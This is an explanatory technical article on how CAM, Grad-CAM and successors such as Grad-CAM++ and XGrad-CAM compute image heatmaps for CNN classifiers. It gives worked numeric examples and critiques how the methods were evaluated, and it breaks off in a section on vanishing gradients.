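# Grad-CAM, its successors and RISE: what image heatmaps show, and why they do not isolate single channels

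## What is a heatmap computed from?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer", on a fixed list. A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is a coloured overlay on the photograph that marks how much each region contributed to the result for one chosen class. Two widely used methods are Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). Grad-CAM uses numbers from inside the network, while RISE hides parts of the photograph and records the resulting output. How much either method can show depends on which numbers the network computes between the pixels and the class probabilities.

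### From pixels to channels

ResNet-50, for example, is a network with fifty layers of weights that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its input is a photograph cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input consists of three colour planes with 150,528 numbers in total.

The first layer holds 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, in this layer 7 by 7 for each of the three colour planes, or 147 in total. The layer places the filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each value by the weight at the same position and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats. After rescaling, a function called ReLU sets negative results to zero. Each filter produces a grid of 112 by 112 numbers, which are high where the patch fits the filter's pattern and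 low or zero elsewhere. This grid is called a channel, or feature map, and each number in it is an activation. The k-th channel of a layer is written $A^k$.

Each later layer repeats the procedure on the channels of the layer before, so a filter deep in the network combines patterns that earlier filters detected. Deeper in the network, the grids shrink and the number of channels grows. ResNets also add the input of each short group of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train but matters little for heatmaps. The layer sizes below are based on those that He and colleagues list.

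| Point in ResNet-50 | Grid | Number of grids | Numbers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 colour planes | 150,528 |
| First layer | 112 × 112 | 64 channels | 802,816 |
| End of second stage | 56 × 56 | 256 channels | 802,816 |
| End of third stage | 28 × 28 | 512 channels | 401,408 |
| End of fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 1,024 channels | 200,704 |
| End of fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 2,048 channels | 100,352 |

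The last row still has two thirds as many numbers as the photograph, but they are spread over 49 positions instead of 50,176, with 2,048 numbers at each position.

Drawing on earlier work, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, offer the intuition that each channel should respond to some visual pattern, so that its grid maps where that pattern occurs. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in a university lecture, describe the usual way to check this for a given channel, which is to pick one (say, number 17 of 128 in a layer with 13 by 13 grids), run many images through the network, and look at the image patches where that channel's activations are highest. Sometimes the patches have an obvious theme, but they don't have to, because the network is trained only to predict the correct classes.

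### From channels to a class score

After the last stage comes global average pooling, which replaces each channel by the mean of its 49 activations. That leaves 2,048 numbers, one per channel, and no record of position. The final layer multiplies each of these means by a weight and adds up the products:

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F_k,\qquad F_k=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

$S_c$ is the class score, or logit, for class c. Many networks add a constant for each class, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it had next to no effect on classification. (They also pool with a sum where Selvaraju and colleagues use a mean. The weights can absorb the constant factor.)

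The 2,048 weights for one class form a vector, the classifier direction. It is called a direction because the 2,048 pooled values can be treated as a point in 2,048-dimensional space, and the class score rises fastest when that point moves along the vector. ResNet-50 has 1,000 such vectors, one for each class.

Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

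$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{S_{c'}}}$$

To see how the weights work, suppose a network has three classes and three channels, which respond to cat-like ears, stripes and drooping jowls. A photograph of a striped cat gives the channels pooled values of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.1.

| Class | Weight: ears | Weight: stripes | Weight: jowls | Class score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.10 | 80% |
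| Zebra | −1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 19% |
| Boxer | −0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −1.15 | 1% |

Several weights are negative. A channel can lower a class's score only through a negative weight, because ReLU leaves no activation below zero and so the pooled value can't be negative. This animal's stripes fit the zebra class well, but its ears, with a weight of −1.0, take 0.8 off the zebra score. If that weight were zero, the zebra's probability would rise from 19 to 34 percent.

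Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, since adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. So the difference between two weight vectors is also a classifier direction, and often a more informative one, because whether a feature is evidence for a class depends on the alternative. Subtracting the zebra vector from the tiger cat vector gives 2.5 for ears, −0.5 for stripes and −0.5 for jowls. Stripes have the largest weight in the tiger cat vector, but they are slight evidence against tiger cat when the alternative is zebra.

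### Gradients, receptive fields and upsampling

A gradient is the change in an output per small change in a number it depends on. Suppose the made-up network also has 7 by 7 grids. Raising one activation in the ears channel by 0.1 raises the channel's mean by 0.1/49 and the tiger cat score by 1.5 times that, about 0.003. The gradient of the score with respect to that activation is therefore 1.5/49, or roughly 0.03, and is the same at all 49 positions.

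The calculation is longer for a pixel, because a change in the pixel passes through every layer before it reaches the score. Standard software works backwards from the score, multiplying the effects together, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel and every activation. Selvaraju and colleagues start from the class score before softmax. The probability would be less suitable because it also changes when another class's score changes, and it hardly responds to anything once it is close to 100 percent.

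Gradients describe only the effects of small changes. Blacking out a cat's ear is a large change that can raise some activations from zero and reduce others to zero, so the gradient at the original photograph may not predict the result.

The receptive field of an activation is the part of the image that can affect it. In the first layer of ResNet-50 this is a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and it grows with every later layer that has filters wider than one position. In the final 7 by 7 grid, the filter sizes and step widths give each activation a receptive field 483 pixels wide, or 427 in a common variant of the network. This is about twice the width of the photograph, so an activation in the middle of the grid can respond to any pixel. Dividing the photograph evenly gives each grid position a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but a bright cell at the top left does not prove that the network used only the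 pixels in that block.

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, defines a narrower receptive field that depends on the photograph. The effective receptive field of a whole channel is the set of pixels with a non-zero gradient for at least one of the channel's positive activations. It excludes pixels that could affect the channel in principle but whose small changes have no effect on it in this photograph.

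A program has to stretch a 7 by 7 grid to lay it over a photograph. This step, called upsampling, usually uses bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The result looks smooth and detailed but is still computed from only 49 numbers. In the study behind The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark*, heatmaps of 14 by 14 had to cover medical scans of typically 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each number covered a square about 143 pixels wide. The researchers thought this stretching might be one cause of the maps' poor results.

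An earlier layer would give a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues expect the last convolutional layers to give the best compromise between position and meaning. In ResNets, they found that their maps distinguished classes much less well as they moved to earlier layers. To get a finer grid, Zhou and colleagues instead removed several late layers from existing networks, which left final grids of 13 by 13 or 14 by 14, and retrained the shortened networks.

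### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

*DiffCAM* (2025) defines a saliency map as a map that highlights the parts of an image that significantly influence a model's prediction. The map therefore describes the model rather than the contents of the photograph. If a network recognises boxers by their leads, a correct heatmap for "boxer" highlights the lead, not the dog. The definition doesn't specify how to measure influence. One can use the activations in a region and their weights, or how far the score falls when the region is hidden, and these two measures can disagree.

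Even a heatmap that correctly shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction shows only where the evidence lies, not whether it is stripes, ears or the texture of fur. Fel (2024) builds much of the argument of his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, on this distinction, and lists it as one possible reason why heatmaps were of little use to people trying to understand a model in complex cases. Selvaraju and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. Their map for "tiger cat" easily locates the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog, but they say the map is so coarse that it is unclear why the network predicts a tiger cat in particular.

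The location of a bright patch is a better clue to which features the network used in some pictures than in others. Zhou and colleagues drew maps for the top five predictions on a photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part, so a reader could make a fair guess at what each score was based on. In the example that opens *CASE* (2025), Grad-CAM's maps for the two most probable classes are nearly identical. *CASE* treats this as a failure to isolate what distinguishes the classes. That may well be right, but two classes can also depend on different features in the same place. In the made-up network, stripes and ears on the cat's head would fall in the same few cells of a 7 by 7 grid, and a bright patch there would be consistent with either.

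### Two families and what they need

The methods differ in what the user must have access to. Methods in the CAM family compute the heatmap as a weighted sum of a layer's channel activations, so the user needs access to the network's internals. CAM (Zhou et al.) takes the channel weights from the final layer, while Grad-CAM computes them from gradients. These methods are fast; Grad-CAM, for example, needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

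Masking methods need only inputs and outputs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes the principle as measuring how the output changes when somebody modifies the input. The simplest version is occlusion, which covers one patch after another and notes how far the probability of the class drops. RISE uses many random masks. Because such methods involve neither channels nor gradients, they work on any model that returns a score, including one that a company offers only through a web interface, and *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023) picked RISE for its comparison for this reason. The price is many runs of the network for a single heatmap. (A third group, which Fel's survey lists separately, displays the gradients of the pixels themselves. These maps are sharp, but Selvaraju and colleagues found them nearly the same for different classes.)

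Both families produce heatmaps with one number per location. An image in pixel space has three colour planes and can show a texture or a shape, and for some models it is easy to get such an image of what a score depends on. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, start from the linear case, in which a model multiplies pixels directly by weights. The weight vector then has one entry per pixel value and can be displayed as a picture of the kind of input that raises the model's score. A classifier direction in ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries, one per channel, so it cannot be displayed as a picture until it is carried back through the earlier layers. Satkiewicz and colleagues report that doing this with plain gradients often gives brittle results.

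Shu is the source of the claim that neither the CAM family nor masking methods can isolate a single channel or a classifier direction in pixel space, and proposes a method meant to do so. Shu writes that CAM-style methods "lack explicit channel-level control", but covers masking methods only in a general remark about existing frameworks.

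## How do CAM and Grad-CAM turn channels into a heatmap?

CAM (Class Activation Mapping) takes its heatmap from the formula for the class score. In a network with global average pooling, that score is a sum over channels, and each channel's term is a sum over grid positions. CAM adds up the channels first, which leaves one value at each grid position. These values form the heatmap, and they add up to the same class score.

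### CAM: the class score as the average of a map

Let Z be the number of grid positions, which is 49 in ResNet-50. Apart from a constant factor, Zhou and colleagues rearrange the class score like this:

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M_c(i,j),\qquad M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The first expression follows the network's order of computation, averaging each channel first. The second multiplies every channel's activation at a position (i, j) by that channel's weight and adds up the products. These sums, one per position, form the class activation map $M_c$. The map's mean equals the class score, so each position adds its own value, divided by Z, to the score.

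A network with three channels of 2 by 2 positions is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a photograph produces these activations:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights for the class are 1, 0.5 and −1. The channel means are 1, 2 and 0.75, so the class score without a bias is 1 + 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. CAM adds up the weighted channels before averaging:

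$$M_c=1\cdot A^1+0.5\cdot A^2-1\cdot A^3=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean of these four numbers is again 1.25. The top left position adds 5/4 to the score, and the bottom right position subtracts 2/4.

The rearrangement works because every position in a channel shares one weight and the only operations between pooling and the class score are multiplication and addition. Many networks are built differently. VGG-16, an older network used in much of the early testing, has three fully connected layers between its last channels and its class scores. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every activation at every position, and a ReLU follows each of the first two. An activation's effect on the class score therefore depends on which units in those layers are above zero, which varies between photographs. As a result, a channel has no single fixed weight for CAM to multiply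 it by.

Zhou and colleagues therefore rebuilt such networks. They replaced the fully connected layers with a convolutional layer of 1,024 channels, followed by pooling and a new final layer, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. The share of images with a wrong top prediction rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent for their VGG network, and from 42.6 to 51.1 percent for AlexNet, an older and smaller network. Two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet's error back down to 44.9 percent. The heatmap also explains the predictions of the rebuilt network, not those of the original VGG-16.

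They also preferred average pooling to max pooling, which keeps only the highest activation in each channel. With max pooling, one strongly recognisable part of an object is enough for a high score, whereas an average rises further if the channel also responds to other parts, so they expected average pooling to produce maps that cover more of the object. When they tested both on the GoogLeNet network, the two versions classified about equally well, but average pooling gave slightly better object boxes, with an error of 56.4 percent against 57.8 percent for max pooling.

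### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

Grad-CAM keeps CAM's weighted sum of channels but computes the weights from gradients, so the network does not need to be modified. Selvaraju and colleagues' procedure has five steps.

1. Run the photograph through the network, and store the channels of one convolutional layer and the score of the chosen class before softmax.
2. Go backwards from that score to the stored layer. This gives one gradient for each activation, and the scores of the other classes play no part.
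3. Average the gradients within each channel. The average is the channel's weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the results and set negative totals to zero with a ReLU.
5. Rescale the map to values between 0 and 1, stretch it to the size of the photograph and lay it over the photograph as colour.

The third and fourth steps in symbols are:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

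*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, still describes Grad-CAM by the same two operations.

On a network with pooling before the last layer, these weights are the CAM weights divided by Z. The gradient there is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position in the channel, so averaging leaves it unchanged. In the three-channel example the gradients are 0.25, 0.125 and −0.25, and the weighted sum is a quarter of the CAM map. The factor disappears when the program rescales the map for display, so the one real difference is the ReLU:

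$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) uses the simplest case of this, a network that assigns a fixed group of channels to each class and computes the class score as the average over that group. The weights are then all equal, so a Grad-CAM-like map is the average of the group's channels and needs no backward pass.

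Each step of the example loses some information. Adding the channels gives 5 at the top left, but you can't tell from the 5 that 4 came from the first channel and 1 from the second. The ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, which raises the map's mean from 1.25, the class score, to 1.75. The map now shows no sign of the third channel, which lowered the score by 0.75. Rescaling then divides every value by 5, so the map no longer shows whether the class score was high or low.

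Because of rescaling, a heatmap can show a clear bright patch for a class that the network has all but ruled out. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a picture of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 percent and the probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located both animals. The researchers reasonably count this as evidence that the method is robust to such manipulation.

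Grad-CAM can start from any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues start from the log probability of the caption for a captioning model, and from the score of one answer for a model that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant. CAM can't be used on these models because they have no layer of pooled channels directly before the output.

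### What the averaged gradient approximates

Where several layers lie between the chosen channels and the class score, the gradients within a channel usually differ from one position to the next. Selvaraju and colleagues call the averaged gradient a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. To linearise the network is to treat the class score, near the present activations, as a plain weighted sum of those activations, with the gradients as weights. On this approximation, removing all activations at one position j lowers the score by:

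$$\phi_j=\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_j}A^k_j$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same quantity from game theory. It treats the grid positions as players in a game and the class score as their joint result. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide such a result, gives each player the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. If the score is linear in the activations, position $j$ adds the same amount in every order, and its Shapley value is $\phi_j$.

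Grad-CAM does not compute $\phi_j$, because it replaces each gradient with the average for its channel. This changes nothing at the layer just before pooling, but Cai notes that at other layers the map may no longer divide the score correctly among the positions. The error can reverse a sign. Suppose a network has no pooling, and the only later layer is linear, with a separate weight for each position. The channel $A^1$ from the example has a single activation of 4, at the top left. If its weight is −1 there and 1 at the other three positions, the channel lowers the score by 4. But the average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM puts +2 in the top left cell. The averaging causes the whole error, since a single linear layer needs no approximation.

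In deeper networks the linear approximation adds an error of its own, because removing everything at a position is a large change.

Averaging still has some merit because it gives each channel a single weight, so the shape of the map comes entirely from the activations. Cai points out that activations preserve the spatial layout of the photograph, while gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried using the largest gradient in each channel instead of the average, and the error in locating objects rose only from 59.65 to 59.96 percent. Several of Grad-CAM's successors differ from it mainly in what they use instead of the averaged gradient.

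### The ReLU and the evidence against a class

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only evidence for a class. They expected negative cells to belong mostly to other classes in the picture. When they left the ReLU out, the error in locating objects rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. Some of this increase is probably due to rescaling. If a program stretches a map with negative values to the range from 0 to 1, the lowest value becomes 0 and cells that were at 0 become positive. In the example, a cell at 0 would move to 2/7 of the maximum, or 29 percent, which is above the 15 percent threshold they used to draw a box around an object.

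Better object boxes are a weak reason to choose a formula. Taking the absolute value of every gradient, which counts evidence for and against the class equally, reduced the error to 58.19 percent, but Selvaraju and colleagues did not adopt the change. The maps looked somewhat worse, and they point out that most ImageNet pictures contain a single class, so the test can hardly detect a map that confuses two classes.

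A negative gradient means that the feature lowers the score. *Demystifying Deep Learning-based Brain Tumor Segmentation with 3D UNets and Explainable AI* (2025), which applies Grad-CAM to brain scans, instead says it means that the feature is unimportant to the model. That would be true of a gradient near zero, at least for small changes. The ReLU acts on the total at each position, not on individual channels, so a channel with a negative weight still darkens the map wherever it responds. Without the third channel, the bottom right cell of the example would be 1 instead of 0.

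The negative weights can be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained to recognise places and used an existing method to label each channel with the concept it responds to. For a picture of a bookstore, the channels with the highest Grad-CAM weights included ones for books and shelves, while those with the lowest weights included ones for sky, road, water and car. On their reading, the absence of these things raises the score for "bookstore". This ranking uses the channel weights before Grad-CAM sums the channels, and the finished heatmap does not show it.

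To show the evidence against a class as a map, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what lies in the highlighted regions should make the model more confident in the class. In the three-channel example the weights become −1, −0.5 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}-5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

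This is the part that the ReLU removed from the ordinary map. Setting all activations in the bottom right cell to zero would raise the class score from 1.25 to 1.75, as the interpretation predicts. Deleting that corner of the photograph might not raise the score, because the neighbouring cells can respond to the same pixels.

Even together, the two maps show only the net effect at each position. In the bottom right cell, the third channel contributes −3 and the second +1. If the second channel had an activation of 6 there, it would contribute +3 and the total would be zero. Both maps would then be blank in that cell because two strong contributions cancel out.

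### Which layer to use

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer but is usually applied to the last one. Selvaraju and colleagues got worse maps from earlier layers in VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNets, which they attributed to early filters responding only to small, local features. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and much more where the network shrinks the grid.

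In a network with global average pooling, the last convolutional layer has another advantage. Its gradients are constant within each channel, so the map before the ReLU divides the class score exactly among locations. No layer of VGG-16 has this property.

Researchers also use the last convolutional layer when they apply Grad-CAM to data other than photographs. *LiteInception* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in light aircraft, computes Grad-CAM at its last convolutional module. Its channels are one-dimensional sequences, so it averages the gradients along each sequence instead of over a two-dimensional grid.

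### Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's map is coarse because it is computed on the grid of the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the detail by combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation. This older method computes the gradient of the class score for every pixel value, but sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Like other maps of pixel gradients, the result is sharp but hardly depends on the class. Guided Grad-CAM stretches the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog.

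Guided backpropagation returns a number for each of a pixel's three colour values, so its product with the Grad-CAM map is an image in pixel space, unlike the ordinary Grad-CAM map. Only the Grad-CAM factor depends much on the class, and that factor is a smooth patch. The stripes in the image come from guided backpropagation, which would produce nearly the same stripes for "boxer", so they are weak evidence that the network used stripes to recognise a tiger cat.

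Selvaraju and colleagues also tested using guided backpropagation's rule inside Grad-CAM, on the way back to the channels. This slightly reduced the error in locating objects, from 59.65 to 59.14 percent, but made the maps worse at distinguishing classes, so they kept the ordinary gradients.

### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues ran user studies of Grad-CAM and, in one case, used its maps to expose gender bias in a classifier of doctors and nurses. They also compared it with other methods in several automatic tests, including the localisation task of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the cells above 15 percent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counts as correct if the predicted class is right and the box overlaps enough with one drawn by a person. The top-5 error allows five guesses. None of the networks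 was trained on boxes.

| Method, on VGG-16 | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM (rebuilt network) | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

(c-MWP, short for contrastive marginal winning probability, traces a prediction back through the network as a set of probabilities.)

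Grad-CAM beat CAM by 0.69 percentage points with one guess and lost by 1.27 points with five. Its one-guess lead is largely due to the classifier. The original VGG-16 classified 69.62 percent of the images correctly, and Grad-CAM drew a correct box for 43.49 percent of all images, or 62 percent of those classified correctly. CAM's rebuilt network classified 66.60 percent correctly, and CAM drew a correct box for 42.80 percent of all images, or 64 percent of those classified correctly. So CAM's boxes were, if anything, slightly better when the network had recognised the object. Grad-CAM's one-guess lead is also small compared with the effect of evaluating it on one crop of each photograph instead of ten, which raised its error by about three points.

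On the same pooled network, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map apart from the ReLU, so a comparison of this kind can reveal little about the two formulas. The test does show that Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM without anyone having to rebuild and retrain the network, which was a practical advance.

The same caution applies to a test on segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to an object or the background. Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps as starting points for training a segmentation model without pixel annotations. Replacing CAM maps from a modified VGG-16 with Grad-CAM maps from the standard one raised the overlap with the correct regions from 44.6 to 49.6 percent. The model still made mistakes. In one picture it found people's faces but not their clothes, possibly because faces are the most distinctive part of a person. In another it missed thin bicycles,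 which are hard to represent on a 14 by 14 grid.

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the named object. Selvaraju and colleagues made the game harder by including the network's top five predictions, some of them wrong. A method could reject a class if the map for that class stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58 percent of cases and c-MWP in 60.30 percent.

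All of these tests compare the map with objects that people have marked. If a network recognised boxer dogs by their leads, a faithful map would highlight the leads and score badly. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps with occlusion maps, which are made by covering one patch of the image at a time. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the patches in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 photographs, the average was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

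Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than the earlier methods. The ranking supports this, although CAM again needed a different network. But 0.254 is low in absolute terms. Its square is about 0.06, so the order of patches in one map accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion, which is an imperfect reference. For example, the appearance of an occlusion map depends on the patch size, and Selvaraju and colleagues chose 35 by 35 pixels for their illustrations because the result looked both sharp and smooth. Even so, covering the part of an image where the Grad-CAM map is brightest will not necessarily cause the largest drop in the score.

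## What do the successors of Grad-CAM change?

Grad-CAM's successors nearly all keep its last steps, in which the program multiplies the channels by weights, adds up the products and usually applies a ReLU. They differ in how they compute the weights. One formula covers them:

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k W^{kc}_{ij}A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In CAM and Grad-CAM, the weight $W^{kc}_{ij}$ is the same at every position (i, j) of a channel. Some successors keep one weight per channel but compute it from the gradients in a different way. Others give each position its own weight, or use no gradients. All of them still sum over channels, so a successor can change how bright a region is, but its map doesn't show which channel made the region bright.

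### Grad-CAM++: only the positive gradients

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) report in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM's map often covers only some of the dogs in a photograph of several, and only part of the dog in a photograph of one. They attribute this to the averaging of the gradients and illustrate it with a made-up network whose three channels have 80 positions each. The activation and the gradient are both 1 where a channel's pattern occurs and 0 elsewhere. The patterns occupy 15, 4 and 2 positions, so Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The two smaller patterns therefore appear at only 27 and 13 percent of the brightness of the largest, although each active position matters equally to the score. Dividing by the number of active positions instead of by 80 would make all three weights equal to 1.

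Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big),\qquad \alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{1}{2+\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

The formula for α is a simplification from *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022). The original contains squares and cubes of the gradient but gives the same values. Where the gradient is zero, α is zero too. One backward pass is enough, as in Grad-CAM.

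In the made-up network the new weights are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, so the largest is 1.8 times the smallest instead of 7.5 times. The gap shrinks this much only because the gradients are as large as 1. If they were 0.01, the second term in the denominator would be at most 0.15, every α would be close to 1/2, and the largest weight would again be 7 times the smallest.

Lerma and Lucas found that real gradients are in this range. For one photograph on VGG-16, most values of the second term lay between −0.2 and 0.15, which put α between about 0.48 and 0.53. Over 10,000 photographs, α clustered around 1/2. Rescaling removes the constant factor, so Grad-CAM++ is in practice close to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging. Lerma and Lucas call this method Grad-CAM+, and found that some programs already used it under the name Grad-CAM.

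They then checked whether Grad-CAM+ performs as well. They took 4,219 photographs that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 50 percent, darkened each one according to its heatmap, ran the network on the result and compared the probabilities of the correct class.

| Comparison (geometric mean of the probability ratio) | Gradients of the class score | Gradients of the probability |
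|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

So most of Grad-CAM++'s gain over Grad-CAM comes from dropping the negative gradients. Calling Grad-CAM++ "equivalent" to Grad-CAM without negative gradients is nearly exact for gradients of the probability, but slightly too strong for gradients of the class score. There Grad-CAM++ keeps a small advantage, and for single photographs the ratio commonly differed from its average by a factor of about 1.5.

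The three-channel network from the CAM example shows what dropping the negative gradients does. Its weights were 1, 0.5 and −1. Without the third channel the map becomes:

$$1\cdot A^1+0.5\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right cell contributed −2 to the CAM map, and Grad-CAM showed it as 0. Now it looks the same as its two neighbours, even though those cells raised the score. Grad-CAM++ gives the same map up to a constant factor, because α happens to be 1/3 in both remaining channels.

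A map with fewer dark regions also leaves more of the photograph visible, which by itself tends to help in a test that darkens photographs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a similar test on VGG-16. On ImageNet, the average percentage loss of confidence after darkening, called the average drop, was 36.8 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6 percent for Grad-CAM. Some of this improvement may come from larger maps. On another photograph collection, Pascal VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ again had the smaller average drop, but darkening raised the network's confidence more often with Grad-CAM (21.4 percent of cases against 19.0 percent).

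They also showed both maps for 250 photographs to 13 people with no knowledge of the field and asked which map better described the object. Grad-CAM++ received 110 points, Grad-CAM received 56, and 84 went to "same". This is good evidence that people prefer the fuller maps, but the participants could not know what the network had used.

The derivation of α is weaker than the results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues require that the weights reproduce the class score, which gives one equation per class for thousands of unknown values of α. To solve for one of them, they differentiate the equation twice and treat α as a constant, although α depends on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also pass the class score through an exponential function before differentiating,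 and the values of α depend on an arbitrary constant in the exponent.

The formula is also unstable, because its denominator can come close to zero. Over the 10,000 photographs, α ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) concludes on theoretical grounds that the ratio and the ReLU can make the map change abruptly after a small change to the photograph or the network. Smooth Grad-CAM++ reduces noise by averaging the maps of several noisy copies of the photograph, but Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) note in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that this can suppress fine detail.

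### XGrad-CAM: an average that ignores empty positions

XGrad-CAM keeps the negative gradients and changes the average. *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (2024) describes it as scaling the gradients by the normalised activations, so that each position counts in proportion to its activation:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

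This corrects the sign error in the earlier example of a network without pooling. There, Grad-CAM gave a positive weight to a channel that lowered the score by 4, because the gradients at its three empty positions were positive. XGrad-CAM ignores the empty positions, so the weight is −1 and the cell correctly shows −4.

In the last layer of a pooled network, such as ResNet-50, all gradients within a channel are equal. Any weighted average of them is therefore the same, and XGrad-CAM should produce the same map as Grad-CAM. But Sahar and colleagues report an average drop of 54.1 percent for Grad-CAM and 64.9 percent for XGrad-CAM on ResNet-50, with standard errors of about 1.4 points. The two formulas can't produce this gap at that layer. It could come from reading the channels before the network's last ReLU, where the gradients vary, or from other differences in the software. Small differences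 in such comparisons are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### RSI-Grad-CAM and vanishing gradients

A gradient can be close to zero even though a feature matters a great deal. Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022), in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, take over a small example from earlier work:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only this gradient gives x no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same thing happens in a classifier when the probability of a class is close to 100 percent.

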